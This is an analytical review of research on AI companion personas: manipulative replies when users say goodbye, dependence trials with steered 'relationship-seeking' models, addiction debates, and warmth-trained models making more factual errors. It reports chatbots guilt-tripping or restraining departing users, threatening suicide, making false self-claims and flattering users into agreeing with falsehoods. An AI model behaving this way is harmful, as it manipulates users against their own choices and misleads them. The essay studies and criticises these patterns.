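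The examples come from interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI personas. They show that the patterns occur, but not how often. The column on money is partly speculative. Users described quarrels that led to a paywall, and one complained that ChatGPT's flattery was tempting them to subscribe again, but for several other patterns the researchers describe how a company could profit and don't show that any has.

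For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had dated an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman's AI boyfriend would act angry and block her, and she would have to win him back. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, "and then you have to pay for more." When a man who used ChatGPT as a companion said he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He set his tiredness aside and asked what was worrying it. Another woman tried to leave a possessive Character.AI companion, which threatened to kill itself.

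Some participants valued the behaviour that worried the researchers, which was companions making false claims about themselves. One man's companion claimed to be autistic and to have grown up with an unsympathetic family, as he had. He said that this helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. A woman who felt lonely on a trip sent her companion a photograph, and it recommended a restaurant where it claimed to have eaten on business. She found the restaurant and felt less lonely, though she knew the story was invented.

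Sixteen people cannot represent all users, particularly as the researchers approached some because they had posted publicly about their relationships. The participants also chose which chats to share. The two papers appear to use some of the same interviews, so they do not independently confirm each other. They also differ on an important detail about a woman whose relationship with Claude began after it added an acknowledgment to an essay. In one paper, Claude thanked "my human partner", and in the other, "my human romantic partner". The difference may come from translation. If the original did not include "romantic", Claude may only have been crediting her help with the essay, and the romance may have started with how she interpreted it.

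### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

The best evidence on a single tactic concerns farewells. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. They searched three collections of conversations for 60 common farewell phrases, including abbreviations such as "gtg", and found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those in the other two collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A company can therefore often detect when a user, particularly an engaged one, is about to leave.

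The researchers then audited six companion apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with the app's chatbot. They then sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each of the 1,200 replies was manipulative, and they agreed on nearly all of them.

By the paper's count, the reply was manipulative 59% of the time at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai. The average for these five commercial apps is 37.4%, though the paper's closing discussion loosely calls it "nearly half". The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. It is a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

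The replies counted in the 37.4% vary widely in severity. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say. Replies that implied the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving made up about 8% of all replies from the five commercial apps. Replies that tried to restrain the user, such as by describing the chatbot grabbing their arm, made up about 5%. A reader who considers only these two kinds manipulative would put the rate at 13% or less.

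Using a simulated user may also have raised the rate. The researchers had told GPT-4o to ask follow-up questions and keep the conversation lively, so a farewell after only four exchanges was sudden. "You're leaving already?" is a more natural reply to that than to a goodbye at the end of a long evening. The researchers also picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some of these may have been written to be clingy. The audit shows that these apps readily produce such replies, but real users may see them more or less often than the simulated user did.

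De Freitas and colleagues next tested whether the replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a farewell, and Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies adapted from the audit. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column below comes from a later experiment, in which other people each read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

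| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Restraint: the chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
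| Curiosity hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one, and the curiosity hook worked best by far. The paper's summary reports that engagement rose by "up to 14×", which refers to the increase in messages from 0.23 to 3.60. The multiple is large because the starting figure is close to zero. In absolute terms, the hook kept people for about 80 more seconds and three or four more messages.

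The comparison may also overstate the hook's effect somewhat. The neutral reply was a wish for a peaceful day, which needs no answer, while "I want to say one more thing" practically requires one. Some of the difference may therefore come from leaving the conversation open, whether or not the reply is manipulative. A fairer comparison would have included a harmless open reply, such as "Before you go, would you like a summary of what we discussed?"

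### Why people stay

The researchers asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, then tested statistically which feelings accounted for the extra engagement. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of it. If people had stayed because they were enjoying themselves, the replies would look much less like manipulation. Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words after all five manipulative replies, but not for the extra time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. This analysis is weaker evidence than the main result, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but could not assign the feelings.

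The researchers read 250 conversations that users had continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the user was polite about it. One person whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm offered to talk again: "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST." Another answered Jessie's pleas with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The polite replies recall the students of the 1990s who seemed to spare a computer's feelings, although here the chatbot had appealed for that consideration.

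A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the curiosity hook needs a relationship to work. Half of them chatted for five minutes before saying goodbye and half for fifteen. After the goodbye, the hook kept both groups chatting for equally long. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than they otherwise would. Fifteen minutes is too short to build much of a relationship, so the experiment cannot show how a plea or a hook would affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. It does suggest that the hook would also work in a general assistant, even if users feel no attachment to it. Joshi and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT, which ended a reply by hinting at further information and adding, "If you want, I'll tell you what it is."

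In the fourth experiment, which looked at the risks to companies, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app that ended with one of the six replies. Pleading and restraint made people much keener to leave the app and warn others about it, and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook, the subtlest tactic, had no detectable effect on any of these, although people did find it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. The figures for legal liability deserve little weight, since people rated the company's liability at an average of 58 out of 100 even when its chatbot had said only "Okay. That's all for now."

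*All in one stroke?* (2021) proposes studying which dark patterns users find unrecognisable, irresistible or unacceptable. The curiosity hook is hard to resist, and users apparently find it acceptable. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints would therefore have reason to drop the pleading but keep the curiosity hook.

The researchers paid adults to chat and told them when to say goodbye, so none of the experiments observed everyday use. Most of the participants also had no reason to care about Jessie. An extra minute and a half does little harm in itself. It could matter if it happens every night, or to someone already struggling to stop, but the experiments do not measure either.

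### Does it matter whether anyone intended it?

De Freitas and colleagues do not know why the apps reply as they do. A company could have instructed its model to cling to users, trained it on what keeps people talking, or used a model that had learned to cling from fiction. The replies look the same to the user in each case.

Chai's result counts against the simple explanation that training for engagement produces needy farewells. In 2023 Chai reported training a reward model on whether people kept talking, yet its app had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps. Perhaps its other training signal, whether people pressed a button to reject a reply, discouraged clingy replies. Chai may also have changed its methods before the audit.

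Joshi and colleagues define dark patterns from the user's perspective, so an unintended one still counts. *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* likewise allows that a website's administrators may not have intended the dark patterns its visitors encounter. This seems right for identifying dark patterns. A persona's plea for the user to stay works the same way whether a designer wrote it or a model learned it, and a definition that required intent would give companies a reason not to check for such pleas.

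Intent still matters when deciding whom to blame. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) distinguishes deliberately deceptive design from a more common failing, in which designers regard humanlikeness as "nice to have" and overlook its effect on users. A company that overlooked the effect deserves less blame than one that planned it, but if it learns of the effect and changes nothing, it has made a design choice. Any company could run an audit like this one on its own product, since it needed just 200 short conversations per app.

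The rate ranged from 59% at PolyBuzz to none at Flourish, so it would be hard to accept a company's claim that it can't control its model's behaviour. Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave, though it is not a perfect comparison because it offers one supportive companion, while PolyBuzz offers millions of characters, many of them romantic or dramatic.

Characters that users create are harder to judge. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have been in keeping with the original. The woman who dated the companion had not read the book and at first thought it was a gentleman. Character.AI had not written the threat, and the user who made the character may never have imagined it. Still, the company supplied the model, offered her the character and was the only party that could have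 stopped the conversation from going that way.

### Telling warmth from manipulation

The evidence suggests judging a persona by how it behaves when the user's wishes and the company's interests diverge, such as when the user wants to leave, save money or keep something private. The persona is manipulative if it makes the user's choice harder by making a false claim about itself, withholding something the user would want to know, or persisting after the user has said no. A persona can be as affectionate as the user likes, provided it does none of these things when the user is trying to choose.

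Suppose a user writes, "Right, I'm off to bed." A chatbot that replies "Sleep well, I enjoyed hearing about your sister" is being warm. It claims an enjoyment it may not have, but this isn't a dark pattern because it doesn't make going to bed any harder. "Before you go, you asked me to remind you about your tablets" is also acceptable. It delays the user for a few seconds, but the user asked for the reminder and gets it at once. "Before you go, there's something I want to tell you" is a dark pattern because it withholds the information the user needs to decide whether to stay. "Don't go, I get so lonely at night" is also a dark pattern because it asks the user to stay for the sake of loneliness that doesn't exist. "Leaving already?" is a grey case. It is a pleasantry if the chatbot says it once, but it is pressure if the chatbot says it every night after the user has asked it to stop.

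This test does not require anyone to know what the company intended or what the model experiences, and an outsider can apply much of it to a transcript. It also allows the kindness that many users value. Hiniker and colleagues would be stricter, allowing a company to design for attachment only where it serves a specific goal of the user's, as it might in therapy.

The test is weaker at detecting harm that accumulates. A chatbot that agrees with everything a user says about their family may never resist any of the user's choices, but the user may still end up with nobody else to talk to. Similarly, the companion's claim to be autistic did not stop the man from doing anything at the time, but it may have made him more willing to keep paying, and this would not be visible in a transcript of one evening.

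The best objection to the test is that some people want a persona that fails it. Someone who chooses a jealous vampire as a lover may be disappointed by a polite goodnight. Novels and films also manipulate their audiences with false claims and withheld information, and people pay for the experience. Users of companion apps generally know that the character is invented. On this view, the test would impose one idea of a healthy relationship on adults enjoying a story, and companies that followed it would make duller products without benefiting anyone.

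A user who wants a vampire character to rage within the story may still want to be able to close the app without an argument. Users can also change their minds. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, one woman told her companion that she disliked how it steered every conversation towards sex, and it answered that this was part of its nature. Whatever she had agreed to at the start, she had withdrawn her agreement, and the persona disregarded her objection.

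In a companion app, a goodbye may be part of the story. A user who tells a vampire character "I must leave you now" could be continuing the scene or trying to end the conversation. A company could let users say in advance which they mean, or have the chatbot drop the character whenever the meaning is unclear. Dropping the character would make it easier to leave, but it would also interrupt some users who were enjoying the scene.

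## Do warmer personas make users dependent?

The farewell experiments measured how a single reply affects a single conversation. Dependence takes longer to develop, so testing for it requires having some people use one persona repeatedly for weeks while others use a different one. Few researchers have run such a test. The most informative, by Kirk and colleagues, found that a month with a relationship-seeking chatbot made people somewhat more attached to it, with no detectable change in their mental health. Smaller trials found less, and psychologists disagree about whether any research has demonstrated addiction.

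### How researchers measure dependence

Questionnaires on emotional dependence cover different topics. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial of ChatGPT, scored emotional dependence on a five-point scale and separately measured problematic use, defined as compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life.

Many other questionnaires adapt older ones about smartphones or gaming. Their questions cover the signs that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed for any behavioural addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, alters their mood and conflicts with the rest of their life, and they need more of it to get the same effect, feel bad when they stop, and return to it after trying to quit. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) warns that such questions can confuse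 emotional dependence with functional dependence. An accountant who works with a chatbot all day and gets irritable when it goes offline would show some of these signs even without caring about its personality.

Kirk and colleagues used a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-term smoker may still crave cigarettes while enjoying them less. If people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, this could be an early sign of dependence and would be easier to tell apart from ordinary fondness.

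To measure liking, the study asked people after each conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. To measure wanting, it assessed separation distress by asking each week how far people agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreeing with it shows sadness that the conversations ended, not an urge to resume them, so the study also asked how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future.

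### A persona on a dial

The researchers needed to make a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking by known amounts. They used a steering vector, a pattern of the kind that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change how strongly it shows a trait. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers. The vector is another list of the same length. Kirk and colleagues added a multiple of it at the 31st layer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta:

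new activity = old activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda), or dose, controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At zero, the model behaves as Meta released it. Positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it cold and formal.

To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 training examples, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Besides claimed feelings and self-disclosure, relationship-seeking here included humour and claims of personal experience. This is much broader than kindness, so the trial cannot show whether a merely kind chatbot would have the same effects.

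The researchers steered the model instead of using a system prompt, which would have been simpler, because users can talk a prompted model out of its persona. They simulated users who asked the model halfway through a conversation to change its manner, for example to act more like a tool. Prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and hardly less coherent.

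The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not. People talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed to the end. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

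### Liking faded and wanting grew

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by about 0.17 points per session while ratings of the others rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the relationship-avoiding versions more engaging over time. A company that asks users for their preferences after one conversation will therefore overestimate how much they will enjoy a relationship-seeking persona a month later. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

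The relationship-seeking versions scored higher on the measures of attachment. The table gives the average difference between the two positive doses and the two negative ones, in points out of 100.

| What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Relying on the AI for advice and wanting to discuss problems with it | +2.7 |
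| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the AI as more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 |

People's sadness when the week's conversations ended rose in every group, by about two points a week on average, and faster at higher doses. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They also felt less understood over time, and this decline was steeper at higher doses too. Kirk and colleagues find the combination worrying. In a good human relationship, the early excitement also fades, but the two people come to understand each other better.

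The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time a goodbye took. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness than those who did not (66 points against 36). But the relationship-seeking versions received no more goodbyes on average than the relationship-avoiding ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The one behavioural test therefore gives weaker evidence than the questionnaires that warmer personas make users dependent.

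Enjoyment, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength (λ) of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because the strongest version seemed excessive. This limits how relationship-seeking a company can profitably make its persona, but it also means that a company guided by users' approval could settle close to the level that produces the most attachment.

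Kirk and colleagues compared their steered model with the 100 models in which they had found relationship-seeking rising each year, to see where existing products stood. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama steered at a λ of 0.28, a little over halfway to the observed peak at 0.5. This placement is rough because the tested doses were half a unit apart, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. The comparison also ends in 2025, and products have changed since.

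### No gain in wellbeing

Users' attachment would be less of a concern if it grew because the chatbot was doing them good. Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection before and after the month. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to their scores. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which is fairly good evidence against a sizeable average benefit or harm over a month.

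People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking version than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points. This difference shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed government policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Personal conversations also raised reliance by 8.6 points, more than the persona did, so the topic of conversation may matter as much to dependence as the chatbot's persona.

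### Beliefs moved too

The largest effect in the table is on whether people saw the chatbot as a tool or a friend. The relationship-seeking persona moved their ratings 14.5 points towards friend, though on average they still placed it nearer to a tool. Most of this shift had already happened when the researchers first asked, after a week.

The questions about consciousness were about AI assistants in general. After a month with a relationship-seeking version, people rated AI assistants 11.0 points more conscious-seeming and were 4.9 points more inclined to believe that they really are conscious or have feelings, though most still believed that they are not. A single session had no clear effect on belief in actual consciousness or feelings. That belief also kept strengthening as the persona became more relationship-seeking, whereas attachment peaked at a moderate level. A persona too effusive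 to be popular could therefore still be the most effective at persuading people that AI assistants have feelings.

### One extra case in 23

Averages can hide a minority who are affected badly, so Kirk and colleagues classified each participant by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, the pattern the researchers associate with dependence.

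They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person would show this pattern, a difference in risk of about 4 percentage points. Combined with their reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people showed the pattern with relationship-seeking versions and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones. The estimate was one additional person in every 11, or about 9 points, when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking version were compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one.

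"One additional case" may sound more serious than what the trial measured. The classification used only the direction of change, so someone whose sadness rose by two points and whose enjoyment fell by one would count the same as someone who had become miserable. About a fifth of the people talking to a deliberately cold chatbot also showed the pattern, and it seems unlikely that all of them were becoming dependent. The trial tested only for an increase in risk. Testing for a change in either direction would have put the one-in-23 result right at the usual threshold of significance, though the one-in-11 result is firmer.

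### How far the trial can be trusted

Kirk and colleagues assigned the doses at random, so the differences between doses within each trial are good evidence of cause and effect. They did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session trial. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but some of this could come from differences between the two groups. The same problem affects the finding that people who discussed policy for a month ended with better emotional health than people who had a single session.

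The main comparisons also pair a relationship-seeking chatbot with an unusually cold one that few companies would want to sell. A company that made its persona only as friendly as an ordinary chatbot would probably reduce attachment by less than the differences in the table.

The steering vector made the chatbot more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but the score rose steadily with λ, so people given the higher values probably also received more flattery and agreement. Some of their apparent attachment to a warm persona may be attachment to a chatbot that agreed with them. This may make little difference to a company choosing a persona, since warmth and sycophancy tend to come together, but it matters to anyone who wants to keep the warmth and remove the dependence.

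The researchers paid people to have short conversations on a fixed schedule. Participants couldn't talk late into the night, and none had chosen the chatbot as a companion. The results describe light use by ordinary adults and provide little evidence about the heaviest users.

### ChatGPT with a warmer voice

Fang and colleagues, seven of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and four at OpenAI, ran a 28-day trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations that were personal, non-personal or about anything they liked. System prompts made the neutral voice professional and the engaging voice expressive and responsive. Text users had ChatGPT's default persona.

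If warmth caused dependence, the engaging voice should have produced the most. But in the March 2025 version of the paper, both the engaging and neutral voices were associated with slightly less emotional dependence than text. There are two problems with treating this result as reassurance about expressive voices.

An automated classifier counted 47% of ChatGPT's text replies as empathetic, compared with 43% of the engaging voice's replies and 29% of the neutral voice's. The fairest test of persona is therefore to compare the two voices, and their results barely differ.

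The other difficulty is that the researchers adjusted for the time people spent talking, which the voices affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text, and those who talked longer ended up more dependent. If a voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes the effect the trial was meant to detect. The results for voice, and the similarly small ones for conversation type, are best read as showing no clear effect in either direction.

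The more consistent finding was that, in every condition, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But people chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but there was no group without a chatbot, so the drop can't be attributed to ChatGPT either.

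Most participants did little more than the trial required, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and after the first week their average dependence was 1.45 on the scale from 1 to 5. Because hardly anyone became dependent, the trial was unlikely to show which persona causes dependence.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups showed no difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

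Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on. Of those who replied, 62% had kept playing word games for at least a while, compared with 22% who had kept using Replika. This counts against the idea that a companion app hooks whoever tries it. This was also the only one of these three trials to track what people did once they were no longer being paid, though it relied on self-reports. Word games are a demanding comparison, since many people play Wordle every day. Participants also had not sought out a companion, so most had no particular reason to keep one.

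The trial had 155 people, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those Kirk and colleagues found, and it compared Replika with no companion rather than comparing two personas. Guingrich and Graziano's findings do suggest how a persona might matter. People who began with a stronger wish for company saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. They mostly described that effect as positive. Loneliness did not predict how humanlike people found Replika. These are correlations within the Replika group, and people who enjoyed the app may have rated both its humanlike qualities and its benefits generously. Some participants attributed mental states even to the word games.

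Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which people encouraged to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. This fits the other trials fairly well. A few weeks of light use can make people somewhat fond of a chatbot, but ordinary adults have not become compulsive users in any trial so far.

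### Three kinds of reported addiction

Some people describe using chatbots compulsively, and trials of light use would miss them. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang et al., CHI 2026) draws on 334 Reddit entries in which people reported their own addictive use of chatbots. Among the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described constant preoccupation, 32% conflict with work or other activities, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. One person kept deleting and reinstalling the app, and said doing anything else made their chest hurt.

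The researchers identified three types. The most common, with 125 entries, was escapist roleplay, in which people lose themselves in stories and characters they create with the chatbot. The pseudosocial companion type, in which people treat the chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist, had 86 entries. The epistemic rabbit hole, in which people endlessly seek information, had 13. The type was unclear in the remaining entries.

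A relationship-seeking persona seems most relevant to the second type. People in this group often mentioned the chatbot's agreeableness, and one described getting hooked on its constant compliments. Character.AI appealed to such feelings when people tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared". People drawn to escapist roleplay more often mentioned being able to customise characters and run many stories at once. Several of them had a history of daydreaming so much that it disrupted their lives. Making the persona less warm might do little for people who struggle to stop because the story never has to end.

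Shen and colleagues call the common factor the "AI Genie," meaning that people get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This is plausible, but Reddit entries cannot show how common addiction is or what caused it. The researchers searched for people who described themselves as addicted, so people who used the same apps happily had no reason to appear in the sample.

### Is it addiction at all?

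Other psychologists think the word "addiction" is premature. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* counts at least four questionnaires for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on criteria for substance abuse. It argues that heavy or habitual use is not an addiction without convincing evidence of impaired control and real harm. People have repeatedly panicked about new technologies, and a questionnaire that assumes an addiction exists will tend to classify some people as addicted. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026) notes that chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis.

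Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues made the same objection to claims of attachment in a 2026 review for *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that none had shown true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). In psychology, an attachment figure is someone a person wants to stay close to, turns to in distress, relies on as a secure base for exploring the world, and misses when apart. Addiction requires loss of control, neglect of other priorities, or continued use despite harm. The review was not exhaustive, and the team had lost the records of its original search, but these standards are also useful for judging newer work.

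By those standards, Kirk and colleagues measured part of attachment and little of addiction. They asked whether people missed the chatbot and wanted to discuss problems with it, but not whether people had lost control of their use or neglected anything because of it. They use "dependency" to mean an early pattern in the ratings that may or may not develop further.

Committed users of companion apps can differ considerably from trial participants. Harvard D3, a Harvard University research institute, describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general assistant ranked it below their human relationships. Some users also grieve when a company withdraws a persona. These findings are better evidence of strong bonds than anything in the trials, but people who form such bonds are more likely to remain users,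 so the findings do not show how often a companion app produces them.

### Do companions reduce loneliness?

Dependence on a companion chatbot might be acceptable if the chatbot relieves loneliness. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an app company's summary of the research, reports that in short experiments, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high social support from the app. Even an hour of relief helps someone who is lonely, and human company may not be available.

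Longer-term results are less encouraging. Moen also describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in which those who used social chatbots more tended to become lonelier, and lonelier people tended to turn to chatbots more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found the same association in both directions. These results could mean that chatbot use and loneliness reinforce each other, or that chatbots have no effect on loneliness, which worsens for other reasons.

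*Social Junk Food* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, discusses a study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It reports that the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest wellbeing, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post treats this as a sign that confiding in a machine does harm. But low wellbeing could also lead people to confide in AI, since unhappy people have more to confide and, if they have few friends, fewer alternatives to a machine.

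The trials avoid this problem, and they support neither the hopeful view nor the alarming one. Using Replika for three weeks did not change loneliness compared with playing word games, and using a relationship-seeking persona for four weeks did not change it compared with using a cold one. A questionnaire at the end of the month could miss a brief benefit, as happened with mood in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. None of the three trials specifically recruited lonely people, who have the most to gain or lose.

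Some users may also benefit from a persona while relying on it too much. *Human 2.0?* (2026) describes interviews with 21 Replika users, who said the app reduced their loneliness but could become addictive. In a follow-up survey, people who felt they gained more wellbeing from the relationship also tended to rely on it too much. This suggests that a company cannot assume its satisfied users are safe from dependence.

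### Who is most exposed

People in distress are especially likely to seek support from chatbots. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for emotional support or similar help. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

Seeking help and becoming dependent are different, but some of the same people appear to be at risk of both. In the follow-up survey that *Human 2.0?* describes, people who relied too much on AI companions tended to be lonelier and more afraid of being judged. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a survey that measured anxiety about rejection and the tendency to see AI as humanlike. Dolan's summary of the survey suggests that people high in both were most at risk. In the ChatGPT trial,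 people who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more, or felt that it shared their emotions tended to be more dependent by the end.

The evidence is mixed. When Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 most psychologically vulnerable people in their Replika group with the other 47, the vulnerable people reported no greater effect on their social lives. However, the groups were small, and the researchers asked about relationships, not dependence. The effect of age is also uncertain. Younger adults in the UK trial were more likely to have already used AI for companionship, but in the ChatGPT trial older participants became slightly more dependent.

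Researchers know much less about minors. Kirk and colleagues cite a report that as many as 70% of US teenagers have used AI companions, but they admitted only adults to their own trials, as did Guingrich and Graziano. Research on teenagers relies largely on self-reports. Namvarpour and colleagues, whose work Shen and colleagues cite, read Reddit posts about Character.AI by users who said they were 13 to 17. Many had started using it for emotional support or creative writing, and some described becoming too attached. As with the adults on Reddit, teenagers without a problem had little reason to post.

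Researchers would struggle to justify giving children a persona designed to make them attached to it. They could instead study what happens when a company makes its persona less relationship-seeking for young users, as OpenAI did with its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. They would need OpenAI to share data on teenagers' use and wellbeing before and after the change. Comparing the two periods would be less conclusive than a randomised trial, but researchers would not have to expose any child to a riskier product.

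## Do personas change what users believe?

A persona could change what users believe in three ways. It could make the chatbot less accurate, so that users read more false statements. It could make users trust the chatbot more, so that they accept more of its answers, right or wrong. Or it could make the chatbot agree with users, so that they become surer of what they already thought. Experiments give good evidence that warmth can make a chatbot less accurate and that agreement makes people surer of themselves. The evidence that a friendly manner increases trust is much weaker. When researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's political views, it succeeds mainly by supplying facts, or claims that sound like facts.

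### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to be warmer and checked whether they still got their facts right. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from conversations shared online and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models, which had 8 to 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten replies.

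The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worst combinations of model and question.

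The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees. Other errors are harder to spot. In an example from a web summary of *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

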